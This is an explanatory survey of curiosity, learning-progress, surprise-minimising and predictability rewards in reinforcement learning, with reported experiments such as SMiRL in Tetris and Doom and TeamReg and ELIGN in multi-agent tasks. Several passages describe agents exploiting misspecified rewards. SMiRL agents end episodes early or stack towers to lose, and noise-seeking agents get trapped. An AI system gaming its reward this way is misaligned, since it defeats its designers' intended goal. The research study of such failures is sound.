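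Jarrett and colleagues prove that the reward vanishes when the networks are ideal, and that for a small enough λ it never falls below the divergence between the true dynamics and the model. In practice, another network, the critic, has to estimate the second term by learning to distinguish the z that belongs to a transition from others that do not. On average, its estimate is at most the true value, and equals it only with a perfect critic and unlimited comparisons. A weak critic therefore lets predictable information leak into z, so the agent receives too little reward in places it has yet to learn.

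They added the method to BYOL-Explore, a DeepMind agent rewarded for errors in predicting learned features of future observations. In a small maze where doing nothing filled the view with random pixels, BYOL-Explore chose to do nothing almost from the start. The hindsight version explored as well as it did without the noise. They then made Montezuma's Revenge repeat the previous action a tenth of the time and withheld the game score. BYOL-Explore stalled at once, while the hindsight version found most of the rooms. Without the repeated actions, the two did equally well. The method needs a few small extra networks, whereas an ensemble needs several full models. Unlike inverse-model features, it doesn't depend on one particular way of describing the image.

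The evidence from Bank Heist is weaker. The hindsight version scored much higher there, and Jarrett and colleagues count the score as a sign of exploration. But in Mavor-Parker and colleagues' experiments, the trapped agent had the high score.

### Learning progress with a second network

Learning Progress Monitoring, the method of *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, returns to the idea of 1991. An error model g learns to predict the logarithm of the error that the forward model made before its latest update, using a short queue of recent errors. The reward compares this with the current error:

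r = g(s, a) − log e(now)

The current error comes from a new observation on which the forward model has not yet trained. At the coin, the two terms are then equal on average, so the false progress disappears. On the handwritten digits, the rewards for the fixed and the random transitions both reached zero after about 150 steps. The rewards of an aleatoric mapping agent took about 400 steps to reach zero, and until then they would have drawn an agent towards the random digits.

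Because of the logarithm, the reward depends on the proportional reduction in error, however small the error already is. In the workshop the error halves every ten visits, so an accurate error model would give the agent a reward of 0.069 per visit (log 2 divided by 10), the same on the hundredth visit as on the first. Cutting an error from 0.0002 to 0.0001 brings as much reward as cutting it from 1.0 to 0.5. Real models eventually stop improving, but until then the agent may keep working to reduce negligible errors. This is a misspecification, because a better error model would not change it.

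*Beyond Noisy-TVs* also proves that the reward is at least a constant times the information gain, which measures how far the new data shift an ideal learner's beliefs about the environment. Under a further condition, the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. The proof assumes that the noise is normally distributed and that the earlier expected error is known exactly. The lower bound allows a large reward for a small gain, so it does not establish the paper's description of the reward as a monotone indicator of information gain.

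The paper compared several methods on a continuous version of MountainCar, a task in which a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley. In the noisy variant, one extra control froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. The table shows how much of the range of positions and speeds each agent covered, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
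| Ensemble disagreement | 91% | 61% |
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 77% | 67% |
| Random network distillation | 46% | 28% |
| Aleatoric mapping agent | 33% | 13% |

Noise reduced exploration least for Learning Progress Monitoring, but the ensemble explored more when there was no noise. Learning Progress Monitoring's six-point lead with noise was also small compared with the spread between its own runs, about 15 points. Its advantage was clearer in a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 positions. It visited an average of 1,348 positions across one noise-free and two noisy versions, 95 more than the next best method.

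### Subtracting the error that will remain

Bhaskara and Wang object that rewarding progress on the latest transition ignores what the same update does to everything else the model has learned. In Curiosity-Critic, the ideal reward is the total fall in error over all the transitions visited so far. Computing it would mean running the model over its whole history after every step, but Bhaskara and Wang show that most of the terms cancel over a full training run. If the error on one transition is e₁ at the visit and then e₂, e₃ and so on up to e_end, the falls add up to

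(e₁ − e₂) + (e₂ − e₃) + … = e₁ − e_end

So the agent can receive e₁ − e_end at the time of the visit. The totals match exactly only if late rewards count as much as early ones. Nobody knows e_end in advance, so a critic φ learns to predict it:

r = e(before the update) − φ(s, a)

Setting φ to zero gives the 1991 error reward, and setting it to the error just after the update gives the one-step progress reward. Unlike the variance used by an aleatoric mapping agent, the critic works with any measure of error and doesn't change how the forward model is trained.

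The critic cannot train on the final error, so it trains on the error just after each update. The two errors soon match in a noisy place. In the grid, the critic's estimate for the random cells came within 5% of the true noise level after 400 of the 35,000 steps. But the errors differ when the place is learnable. After 20 visits to the workshop, the critic should output φ = 0, which would give a reward of 0.25. If it has instead learned the latest error after an update, it outputs 0.233 and the reward is 0.017, the same as for one-step progress. This happened to some extent in the grid, where the estimate for learnable cells rose for about 500 steps before it began to fall.

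| Reward in the grid | Last 5,000 steps spent in the learnable half | Final error on learnable cells |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0% | 7.11 |
| One-step fall in error | 32% | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 43% | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation, applied to position | 53% | 2.22 |
| Error minus learned critic | 71% | 1.86 |
| Error minus true noise level | 95% | 1.74 |

Time in the learnable half does not fully explain the final error. A critic stored as a table with one entry per cell kept the agent there for only 32% of the last steps and ended with an error of 1.91. A bonus for rarely visited cells kept it there for 59% and ended with an error of 5.59. The model trained on one new observation at a time and could forget earlier cells, so the order of visits may have mattered. Bhaskara and Wang did not test ensembles, aleatoric mapping agents or Learning Progress Monitoring in the grid,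 so it is unclear whether Curiosity-Critic improves on them.

### When the second estimate is wrong

If an estimate of noise is too low, the agent is rewarded for visiting noisy places and keeps returning, but each visit supplies data that raise the estimate until the reward disappears. Bhaskara and Wang describe this as a self-correcting loop, though they did not test it separately. An estimate that is too high does not correct itself, because a learnable place then gives no reward and the agent stays away, so it collects no new data there. The same can happen when an ensemble agrees too early or a hindsight summary leaks. These rewards may therefore be more likely to leave places unexplored than to trap the agent permanently.

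No experiment on these six methods clearly shows an agent exploiting the errors of a second learned network. The closest case is the one-step progress agent in the grid, which spent 68% of its late steps on random cells, compared with 57% for an agent moving at random. That agent used no second network, and its false progress came from measuring the error twice on the same observation.

The evidence that agents exploit errors in learned estimates is indirect. The gap between 71% and 95% in the grid shows that the critic's mistakes hurt performance, but not that the policy learned to visit the cells where the critic was most wrong. In MountainCar, the aleatoric mapping agent lost more than half of its coverage when noise was available. It may have been exploiting a poor noise estimate, but the control that produced the noise also froze the car, so even an agent that didn't seek noise would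 have covered less ground whenever it happened to use that control.

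## Rewarding the avoidance of surprise

Reversing the sign of a prediction-error reward produces the error-avoider, which never left the still room in the three-room example. However, a well-known theory in neuroscience holds that all living things act to avoid surprise, and researchers have trained surprise-avoiding agents that play a small version of Tetris almost perfectly without seeing a score.

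### The free-energy principle and the dark room

The theory is the free-energy principle of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. It treats an organism as having a model of the world, which includes its body and its habits as well as its beliefs, and which gives a probability p(o) to each sensory observation o. The organism cannot easily compute the surprise, −log p(o), because the causes of what it senses are hidden. It can hold a provisional belief q about those causes, and free energy is then, as *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) sets it out,

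free energy = −log p(o) + KL(q ‖ the correct belief given o)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative, so free energy is never smaller than the surprise. Perception lowers free energy by improving q, and action lowers it by changing what the organism observes. The effect of action resembles that of a reward for avoiding surprise.

The standard objection is that an organism could best avoid surprise by finding a dark, silent room and staying there. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) debate this objection as a conversation in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*. Friston replies that the entropy of the sensory signals is low in a dark room, but the average surprise under the organism's own model need not be. Most animals have evolved to expect a varied world, so they find the dark room surprising and leave, while some cave animals have evolved to expect darkness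 and stay.

Suppose a creature's model gives darkness a probability of 0.01 and light 0.99. Each moment in the dark then carries a penalty of 4.6 nats of surprise, even if the darkness never changes, while each moment in the light carries a penalty of 0.01. But if the creature updated its model during its time in the dark, it would soon expect darkness, and the penalty would shrink. The penalty therefore lasts only if the creature keeps expecting light despite the evidence. A prediction that stays fixed while the organism changes the world to match it is a goal, like the setting on a thermostat.

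Thornton, the information theorist in the conversation, presses this point with the example of four camera robots in a football stadium. All four minimise surprise, but they assign probabilities differently, and each sees a pink blob in a corner of its image. One crashes into a barrier while trying to see the blob's edge more sharply. Another does nothing. A third wanders into a back room and films a tartan flag. The last recognises an elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston answers that evolution or a designer would select the robot with the lowest average free energy for its environment. Clark objects that someone must first decide what job the robots should be judged on. Friston replies that the job is to keep free energy low over time, but by that standard the robot filming the flag may well do better than one that films the match.

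The argument resumed in 2020 with *The Dark Room Problem*, in which Sun and Firestone point out that hunger will not drive a surprise-minimiser out of the room, because someone sitting in the dark can predict growing hunger perfectly well. They also argue that "we predict that we won't stay in dark rooms" is either false or trivially true, since the same move explains any behaviour, including dancing, which people would do because they predict that they won't stay still. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that organisms hold deep-set, optimistic expectations, such as an adequate blood sugar level even during a famine. They say the theory is testable because, once the body and its niche have fixed the first expectations, everything else has to follow from minimising long-term error. In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone answer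 that a prediction is optimistic only relative to what someone wants. They add that people often predict something bad, such as drinking too much tonight, and then work to prove the prediction wrong.

The defenders can attribute an animal's expectations to evolution, but an artificial agent has no such source. Engineers who want it to leave the dark room have to supply the expectations themselves, which amounts to specifying the goal. That may be a good way to specify a goal, but the agent's behavior then depends on the supplied expectations as well as the reward.

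### A predictor refitted in every episode

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, tried surprise avoidance with no built-in expectations about which states are good. The name stands for surprise minimising reinforcement learning. Its predictor is a density model, p_θ(s), which gives each state a probability without looking at the previous state or the action. The model starts afresh in each episode, meaning one run of the game or task, and after every step the agent refits it to all the states visited so far in that episode. The reward for reaching a state is

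r = log p_θ(s)

where θ stands for the model's parameters just before the new state joins the data. In Tetris, θ is a list with one number per cell of the board, the fraction of steps on which that cell has held a block. A full cell adds log θᵢ to the reward and an empty one adds log(1 − θᵢ). For simulated robots, the model fits a separate bell curve to each joint rotation and each speed.

A density model penalises variety, even when the variety is predictable. If an agent alternates between two rooms on a strict schedule, a good forward model would predict every move, but under a density model the agent still receives a penalty of about 0.69 per step.

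The link to entropy follows from the split of expected surprise in the first section. Let d be the distribution of states that the policy produces at a given step. Then

average of −log p_θ(s) = H(d) + KL(d ‖ p_θ) ≥ H(d)

where H(d) is the entropy of d. Adding this up over the steps of an episode, Berseth and colleagues conclude that raising the total reward pushes down an upper bound on the entropy of the visited states. Strictly, the inequality needs a predictor that does not depend on how the current episode has gone, and theirs does. Take a policy that picks one of two rooms at random when the episode starts and never leaves it. Across episodes its state has an entropy of 0.69, but within each episode the surprise soon drops to nothing. The reward therefore limits variety within an episode, and may allow plenty of it between episodes.

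Because the model learns from the agent's own history, the agent can earn more reward by influencing what the model learns to predict. Suppose a lamp has been off for 4 of the first 8 steps. The model gives "off" a probability of 0.5, so finding the lamp off earns −0.69. If the agent keeps it off for the next 12 steps, the fraction rises to 16 out of 20, and finding it off now earns −0.22. Berseth and colleagues intend this effect, and illustrate it with a robot that builds a shelter in changeable weather. The shelter is surprising at first because it is unfamiliar, but each quiet hour inside makes the model predict the next one with higher probability.

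It also means that the reward depends on more than the current state. The reward for "off" could be −0.69 or −0.22, and a policy whose only input is the lamp's state cannot distinguish the two cases. Berseth and colleagues therefore add θ and the step count t to the policy's input. The count matters because one more dark step moves the estimate from 4/8 to 5/9 early on, but only from 400/800 to 401/801 later. The current θ and t, together with the next state, determine the next θ, so the reward rule is fixed and standard learning algorithms apply. The rule is no longer fixed in one variant, which computes surprise on images compressed by a network that keeps training across episodes. Berseth and colleagues report that this did no harm in practice.

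The policy can gain little by exploiting the predictor's mistakes. Given the episode so far, the average reward is at most the negative of the next state's true entropy, and any error in the model lowers it. Gaps in the state description can still cause problems, since an agent whose description left out fireballs would have no reason to dodge them.

### Tetris, fireballs, a haunted house and a robot on a cliff

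The baselines were two curiosity methods (random network distillation and the inverse-model module of Pathak and colleagues) and an "oracle" trained on the real task reward.

The Tetris board was 4 by 10 cells, and each piece was made of three squares. After 3,000 rounds of training, the SMiRL agent played almost perfectly and no longer died, matching an oracle agent that lost a point for each death. Clearing rows keeps the board low and nearly empty, so most steps look like earlier ones. The two curiosity agents piled up ever more varied patterns of blocks, and their scores got worse during training. In two Doom scenarios where enemies throw fireballs at the player, the SMiRL agent learned to dodge, while the curiosity agents again got worse. These results are averages over six training runs.

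Berseth and colleagues first had to change the rules of both games, as they describe in an appendix. In Doom, the agent learned to end the episode as soon as possible, because that returned it to a familiar starting state. They therefore turned on "god mode", which keeps the player alive. In Tetris, the agent quickly stacked pieces in a single tower and lost. (Rewards in Tetris are never above 0, so a shorter game also accumulates fewer penalties.) They let the episode continue after a loss, with an empty board but the same density model, so that the agent still experienced the variety that losing produces. The good play therefore came partly from the reward and partly from rules that stopped the agent from ending the episode early. Berseth and colleagues fixed this misspecification by changing the environment and left the reward formula as it was.

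The robot was a simulated humanoid confined to a plane. In one task it started sliding towards a cliff at 1 metre per second, in another it stood on a treadmill moving backwards at that speed, and in a third it balanced on a pedestal while objects hit it. Over 12 training runs, SMiRL reduced the share of episodes with a fall in all three tasks. The robot learned to brace itself against the ground at the edge of the cliff and to jump forward on the treadmill. The curiosity agents jumped off the cliff and the pedestal, which produced varied observations. When episodes had a fixed length regardless of falls, SMiRL still worked on the cliff and the pedestal but struggled on the treadmill.

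In the haunted house, enemies chase the agent through a maze. A safe room lies on the far side, behind doors that change position in every episode. On its own, SMiRL did not explore enough to find the room. Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for rarely visited places, and the agent then learned to search for the doors, accepting more surprise early in the episode in return for much less later. The treadmill robot also needed a novelty bonus to develop a decent walking gait.

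In two further experiments, Berseth and colleagues put Friston's reply into practice by giving the density model expectations in advance. In each, they chose a goal and stored it in the model's initial data. For Tetris, they filled the data with a picture of the board they wanted, such as a box or a checkerboard, and the agent arranged its blocks to resemble the picture. For walking, they started the model with eight recorded walks of 256 steps each and combined the surprise reward with a task reward. The robot learned faster and fell less than it did without the recordings.

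SMiRL can also serve as a small addition to an ordinary reward. Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, used it for an agent that set hourly electricity prices in a simulated office, where the main reward was for a low energy bill. With a weight of 0.12 on the surprise term, the agent reached the same result in about 50,000 training steps instead of 110,000. A weight of 0.01 made no real difference. At 0.25 and above, the agent settled on a worse policy than with no surprise term, perhaps because it explored too little. The simulated workers also moved much of their consumption into a spike just before the expensive hours. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that such spikes would be bad for the grid on a large scale, and they blame the energy reward, which did not account for that harm.

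### Why the environment has to be unstable

Berseth and colleagues require an unstable environment for SMiRL, meaning one where disruptive events occur even if the agent does nothing purposeful. Tetris pieces keep falling and enemies keep firing, so the agent has to act to keep its surroundings predictable. They say that in a static environment the agent may find low-entropy policies trivially. This is the dark room problem again, and SMiRL has no built-in expectations that would make the room surprising.

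They also propose measuring instability by comparing the state entropy of a random policy, a policy trained with SMiRL and a curious policy trained with random network distillation. In a stable world, the random policy's states should be almost as orderly as SMiRL's, while the curious policy visits a much wider variety. In an unstable world, the random policy's states should be nearly as varied as the curious policy's, and only SMiRL lowers the entropy. The entropy gap is calculated by subtracting the random policy's entropy from that of each trained policy and adding the two results. A negative sum indicates instability.

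| Environment | Curious agent minus random | SMiRL minus random | Entropy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom (Defend the Line) | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Assault | 11.3 | −56.9 | −45.6 |
| Space Invaders | 1.9 | −10.2 | −8.3 |
| River Raid | −5.5 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

The last five are Atari games, and Berseth and colleagues expect SMiRL to do poorly on most games of that kind.

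The measure is more useful for describing environments than for guiding design. A designer has to train both agents before computing it, and by then could look at what they do. It also depends on how many pixels or cells the state contains, which makes different games hard to compare. SMiRL lowered entropy more than twice as much in Gravitar as in Tetris, yet Gravitar counts as stable because the curious agent raised entropy by even more. In River Raid, the agent trained to reduce entropy ended up with higher entropy than random play, which suggests that the training failed, whatever the environment is like.

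### An agent that picks its own sign

If one sign of the reward suits Tetris and the other suits a maze, an agent might learn which to use. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) keep SMiRL's density model and let the reward be either log p_θ(s) or −log p_θ(s) for a whole episode. They choose the sign with a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks among a few options and learns which gives the best results, while still occasionally trying the others. The policy receives the current choice as part of its input, so it can act according to the reward in use.

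The bandit needs a score of its own, and it cannot use the task reward. Hugessen and colleagues measure how far the agent has moved the entropy away from what random behaviour produces:

score = |H(episode) − H(random)| / |H(random)|

Suppose random behaviour gives an entropy of 100, an agent that avoids surprise lowers it to 60, and one that seeks surprise raises it to 110. The scores are 0.4 for avoiding surprise and 0.1 for seeking it, so the bandit will mostly choose avoidance. The reasoning is that a random agent controls nothing, so a large departure from its entropy in either direction is a sign of control.

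This worked in the environments built to show the contrast between seeking and avoiding surprise. In a static maze, the surprise-avoiding agent stood still, while the surprise-seeking and adaptive agents reached the exit. In Tetris, the adaptive agent settled on avoiding surprise and regularly survived the full 200 steps. In a third game, the player catches butterflies that move at random. Each catch removes a source of variety, so an agent has reason to catch butterflies if it avoids surprise and to leave them alone if it seeks surprise. On a large 32-by-32 map, the adaptive agent chose to avoid surprise and caught more than half of the butterflies.

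On a small map of 10 by 10 cells, random movement already catches most of the butterflies, so seeking and avoiding surprise changed the entropy by about the same amount, and the bandit settled on seeking surprise instead. On a large map crowded with butterflies, the bandit again chose to seek surprise, and the agent caught few. In both cases the score correctly measured how much difference the agent made, but avoiding butterflies made at least as much difference as catching them, and the game rewards only catching them. The problem is a misspecified score, which more accurate entropy estimates would not fix.

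Hugessen and colleagues also tested games not designed around entropy. In simplified versions of Freeway and Breakout, the adaptive agent scored about as well as one trained on the game's own reward. Simplified versions of Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix were poor candidates because an agent trained on the score ended up with about the same entropy as a random one, so seeking or avoiding surprise has little to do with playing well. In the full Atari version of Freeway, the surprise-avoiding agent scored zero, and the adaptive agent did slightly better than one that only sought surprise.

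### The case for the opposite sign

The critics can point to the curiosity experiments, in which rewarding agents for seeking the unfamiliar often helped when task rewards were rare. A penalty on surprise discourages such exploration, and SMiRL itself needed a novelty bonus in the haunted house and on the treadmill. Orderly habits also do not show that an agent values order. Someone who has found the best route to work takes it every day, which makes the commute predictable whatever the person cares about. SMiRL's success at Tetris may have a similar explanation, because staying alive in that particular game keeps the board looking the same.

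Berseth and colleagues argue that seeking surprise and avoiding it are complementary. Curiosity methods measure surprise against everything the agent has seen, while SMiRL measures it within one episode. An agent can therefore explore widely over its training to find more predictable episodes.

*Curious Inferences*, a 2020 reply to Sun and Firestone by Seth, Millidge and colleagues, derives curiosity from surprise avoidance. An agent that minimises free energy over a long future has to minimise expected free energy, which includes a term that rewards information gain. So the agent leaves the dark room and accepts some surprise now in order to predict better later. Sun and Firestone object that "long" could mean a day or a lifetime, so the theory could fit nearly any result. They also point out that replaying a favourite song, or taking a long-planned trip when terminally ill, does little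 to improve anyone's later predictions. Seth and colleagues concede that the approach may not explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail, and they describe the free-energy principle as a framework rather than a testable hypothesis.

In *Tracking Emotions*, Schillaci, Ciria and Lara (2020) treat accurate prediction and the search for novelty as competing pressures. They propose resolving the conflict by tracking how fast prediction error falls, which is the same quantity that progress-seeking agents are rewarded for.

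A recent proposal puts both signs into one formula. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, criticise SMiRL for lacking the expectations that would make a dark room surprising. They also criticise the bandit, because each switch changes the policy's target for reasons that have nothing to do with the environment. Their ideal reward for an action is

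U = I − λN

where I is the information the agent expects to gain about how the environment works, N is the expected entropy of the noise in the next state, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Since expected surprise is I + N, this equals the expected surprise minus (1 + λ) times the part that no learning can remove. Unlike SMiRL, it does not penalise variety that the agent can predict.

The ideal is hard to compute. Furutanpey and Dustdar planned to estimate I from disagreement among several networks, but the networks converged and the disagreement shrank to about 10⁻⁷. They instead used a bonus that decreases as the number of visits increases. They also froze every component of the reward for a set period so that the policy had a stable target.

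In the three rooms, an agent with the ideal reward would start in the workshop, where I is positive. It would avoid the coin flips, which offer no information and carry a penalty of 0.69λ per visit. Once it had learned the machinery, the workshop and the still room would both give a reward of 0, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one to the other or to make anything with the machines.

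## Rewarding agents for being predictable to others, up to 2023

The agents described so far sought or avoided being surprised, but in a group it often matters more whether an agent surprises the others. Two people carrying a table through a doorway do better if each can tell where the other will step, and a robot is safer to work beside if people can tell where its arm will go next. Several researchers have tried to use prediction error to train agents to be predictable. Their methods differ in whose error they measure and in what input the predictor receives, and that input determines what the agent learns.

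### A robot that finishes what someone else started

At 14 months, infants who see an adult drop a clothes peg while hanging up a towel will fetch the peg without being asked or offered a reward. Nagai (2019), in *Predictive learning*, proposes that prediction error could explain this. As under the free-energy principle, a learner can reduce its error by updating its predictor or by acting to make its prediction come true.

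In the experiment that Nagai reviews, a robot first learned on its own to push a blue toy car and to cover a red marker. Its predictor, a small probabilistic model of how actions follow one another, linked reaching for the side of the car to pushing it, and reaching straight for the marker to covering it. The robot then watched a person reach for the car. If the person pushed it, the outcome matched the prediction and the robot did nothing. When the car was too far away for the person to reach, the predicted final state did not occur and the prediction error rose. This rise triggered the predicted action, so the robot pushed the car itself.

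The robot acted on a forecast about somebody else because its predictor did not distinguish that person from the robot itself. Nagai traces this to an earlier experiment, in which a robot with deliberately poor vision learned to link its motor commands to the hand movements it saw. It could not tell its own hand from its carer's, so it linked both to the same command. Both links remained after its vision sharpened enough to separate the two hands.

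Nagai argues that the robot only looks as if it wants to help. If the person were trying to pull the car towards himself, the robot would complete the pull by dragging the car towards its own body, away from the person. Nagai notes that the model does not yet include taking another's perspective, which children also learn later.

The experiment shows that reducing prediction error can be enough to produce a helpful act, but the designers supplied the reaching, pushing and covering movements and the rule that a rise in error triggers them. An agent with more freedom could also lower its error by looking away. The rule doesn't depend on why an action stopped, so the robot would presumably also push a car that the person had decided to leave alone. These problems would remain even with a perfect predictor of what people usually do next, so they are misspecifications.

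### Training teammates to predict each other

An agent can change its own behaviour to match what others predict it will do. *Promoting Coordination through Policy Regularization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Barde and colleagues, 2019) introduces TeamReg, a training method based on this idea.

Roy and colleagues wanted to solve an exploration problem. When several agents learn at once, they may earn reward only if all of them do the right thing at the same moment, which rarely happens by chance. Roy and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that act like the wheels of a vehicle, which moves only if both turn the same way. When they replaced the second agent's choice of direction with a choice between agreeing and disagreeing with the first agent, the pair learned much faster. Coordinated agents tend to be predictable to one another, and their method, TeamReg, is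 based on the hypothesis that making agents predictable will make them coordinate.

Each agent's policy network gets extra outputs that predict what each teammate is about to do, using only what the agent itself observes. Write aⱼ for the action of agent j and âᵢⱼ for agent i's prediction of it. The prediction error is

Eᵢⱼ = average of (aⱼ − âᵢⱼ)²

and training adjusts agent i to maximise

expected return − λ₁ · (sum of Eᵢⱼ over teammates j) − λ₂ · (sum of Eⱼᵢ over teammates j)

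The λ₁ term trains agent i to predict its teammates, and the λ₂ term trains it to do what they predict. When agents choose from a list of actions, a Kullback–Leibler divergence replaces the squared error. Neither term is strictly a reward, because training directly computes the gradient of the error with respect to the policy, which requires access to every agent's network. The extra outputs are only for training, and the designers can remove them afterwards.

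Eⱼᵢ cannot fall below the variance of agent i's action given what agent j can see, however well j predicts. So the λ₂ term penalises an agent for responding to anything its teammate cannot see. For example, if only one of two agents can see a hole in the floor, that agent raises the error by stepping around it.

Roy and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks. In Spread, three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding. In Bounce, two agents joined by a spring must bounce a falling ball off the spring into a target. In Chase, two agents must trap faster prey against a wall. In Compromise, two agents are again joined by a spring, but each is rewarded only for reaching its own landmark. The table shows average returns over ten training runs.

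| Task | Neither term | λ₁ term only | TeamReg (both terms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 159 | 183 | 216 |
| Bounce | 4.0 | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| Chase | 834 | 946 | 917 |
| Compromise | 18.1 | 12.9 | 8.8 |

The gain on Spread is clear, and more than half of it came from adding the λ₂ term. But a control with a different policy network structure and no prediction terms scored 221 on the same task. Roy and colleagues also count Bounce as a significant improvement, but the standard errors there were 1.6 without the terms and 1.3 with them, so the evidence is weaker. In a simulated football game, agents hardly ever scored with or without TeamReg.

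On Spread, the prediction errors were small at first because untrained agents barely moved, and they grew as the agents became more active. TeamReg then pushed the errors lower than the λ₁ term alone could. After about 8,000 episodes, when the agents began to master the task, the errors rose again because the task reward had become strong enough to outweigh the two prediction terms. Roy and colleagues suggest that predictability mainly guides exploration while there is little reward to learn from.

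In the Compromise task, the agents' interests differ, and a good pair visits the two landmarks in turn. With TeamReg, one agent often became passive, and the other dragged it around and collected all the reward. Roy and colleagues trained each method 150 times on this task while searching for good settings. They found large imbalances between the agents only with TeamReg, and always when λ₂ was high. Eventually the passive agent was dragged onto its own landmark by chance often enough to learn the landmark's value, and it began to pull back. Its partner had never learned to compromise, so the average return fell.

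In a later doctoral thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Roy writes that the passive agent became "subservient to its teammate" and neglected its own goals. An agent that lets itself be dragged is probably easy to predict, so better predictions would not have prevented this. Roy concludes that designers need prior knowledge of a task to tell whether an extra objective such as predictability will help. The original paper also warns that an attacker who took control of one agent could use it to influence teammates trained to coordinate with it.

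### ELIGN: the same idea without a shared trainer

TeamReg works only if one training process has access to the internals of every agent. In *ELIGN* (short for "expectation alignment"), Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) wanted a reward that each agent could compute alone from what it sees around it. They took inspiration from animal groups such as locust swarms, which move together although each animal responds only to its neighbours. In their main example, a group of agents must occupy as many goals as there are agents. If one agent is closest to a goal, its neighbour should expect it to go there and should look for a different goal itself. Agents make this division of labour possible by doing what their neighbours expect.

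Each agent i trains a forward model fᵢ, which takes its current observation oᵢ and its action aᵢ and predicts its next observation oᵢ′. An observation lists the positions and velocities of the agent and of everything nearby. In most of the experiments, agents saw only as far as 0.5 units in a world 2 units wide, and the entries for anything further away were zero. The ideal reward is

rᵢ = −average over neighbours j of ‖oᵢ′ − fⱼ(oᵢ, aᵢ)‖

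where the neighbours are all the agents that i can see, including i itself. The reward is highest when the neighbours' models correctly predict what agent i observes next.

An agent that trains alone has no access to its neighbours' models. It therefore uses its own model in their place, and restricts the observation to the part that neighbour j can also see, written oᵢⱼ:

rᵢ = −average over neighbours j of ‖oᵢⱼ′ − fᵢ(oᵢⱼ, aᵢ)‖

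The agent adds this to the task reward with a small weight, one divided by the number of entries in the observation. The forward model keeps learning throughout. In tasks with opponents, Ma and colleagues reverse the sign and average over the opponents the agent can see, which is meant to reward the agent for being hard for those opponents to predict.

The experiments compared three versions of the reward, which encouraged the agent to be predictable to itself, predictable to its team, or unpredictable to its adversaries. The baselines were the task reward alone and two curiosity bonuses. Because the curiosity bonuses use the same kind of error with the opposite sign, this comparison directly tests which sign works better in a group.

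In cooperative navigation, the agents must cover all the goals. In mixed navigation, half the agents are large and slow, and the other half are small and fast. In physical deception, the agents must occupy a goal without revealing its location to an adversary. In predator-prey, they flee from slower pursuers, and in keep-away, they must hold a goal while adversaries try to push them off it. The table shows the average task reward over five training runs.

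| Task | Task reward only | Better of two curiosity bonuses | Predictable to itself | Predictable to team | Unpredictable to adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation, 3 agents | 139 | 134 | 156 | 141 | – |
| Mixed navigation, 4 agents | 284 | 286 | 292 | 312 | – |
| Physical deception, 2 against 1 | 94 | 85 | 70 | 102 | 92 |
| Predator-prey, 2 against 2 | −4.7 | −3.6 | −7.6 | −7.7 | −2.5 |
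| Keep-away, 2 against 2 | 4.6 | 11.9 | 12.8 | 3.0 | 19.5 |

Predictability helped in both cooperative tasks. In the competitive ones, results depended heavily on the version of the bonus. Agents trained to be predictable to themselves did much worse at deception than agents with no bonus, and both predictable versions did worse in predator-prey. Ma and colleagues conclude that surprising opponents is often the better strategy in competition. The version that did this also scored highest in simulated football, but only narrowly, with 0.025 against 0.024 for curiosity.

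In every row, one of the three versions came first, but which one varied, and some of the leads are small compared with the variation between runs. A designer would have to know in advance which version to use. That would be hard in predator-prey, where rewarding agents for being predictable to themselves did worse than no bonus with two agents on each side, but had the best result with four, −9.1 against −28.8 for the task reward alone.

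ELIGN's lead over curiosity grew with larger teams in physical deception and predator-prey, but nearly disappeared in keep-away and cooperative navigation. In cooperative navigation with five agents, the best ELIGN version scored 498 and the best curiosity bonus 497. In mixed navigation with six agents, both ELIGN versions (647 and 639) beat the task reward alone (617), but curiosity reached 703. Ma and colleagues suspect that neighbours of different sizes and speeds are harder to predict, which makes the model's errors a misleading signal. When the agents trained with a shared evaluator that saw everyone's observations and actions, ELIGN also scored below the task reward alone in physical deception and keep-away.

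Ma and colleagues also tested coordination more directly in two experiments. In the first, they placed all the agents at the same distance from every goal, so no assignment of agents to goals was obviously best. Agents with the ELIGN reward spread out over the goals, while agents without it headed for the same one. In the second, they paired agents with partners from separate training runs, and some version of ELIGN performed best in three of the five tasks.

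Ma and colleagues also added random noise to the forward model's predictions and found that task performance fell as the model got worse. The model's error accounted for about a quarter of the variation in performance (an R² of 0.24). They take this to mean that the method needs an accurate model. They think predictability did well overall because these tasks require less exploration than Atari games, and they expect harder tasks to need both curiosity and predictability. In a rescue operation, for example, curiosity would help with the search and predictability with carrying the injured.

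### Expected actions and predictable results

The ELIGN formula's results are hard to interpret because the forward model receives the action the agent took and predicts only what happens next. A low error therefore shows that the result of the action was easy to predict, but the action itself may have been hard to predict.

Suppose an agent stands at position 0 on a line, with a goal at position 1. The floor toward the goal is slippery, so an agent heading there lands at 0.8 or 1.2 with equal probability. The floor in the other direction is dry, and walking that way takes the agent to exactly −1. Its teammate has learned that the agent goes to the goal 95% of the time in situations that look like this to the teammate.

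For the action "go to the goal", a perfect forward model predicts the average landing place, 1.0, and is off by 0.2 whether the agent lands at 0.8 or 1.2. For "walk away", it predicts −1.0 with no error. ELIGN therefore gives a reward of −0.2 for the action the teammate expected and 0 for the action it didn't expect.

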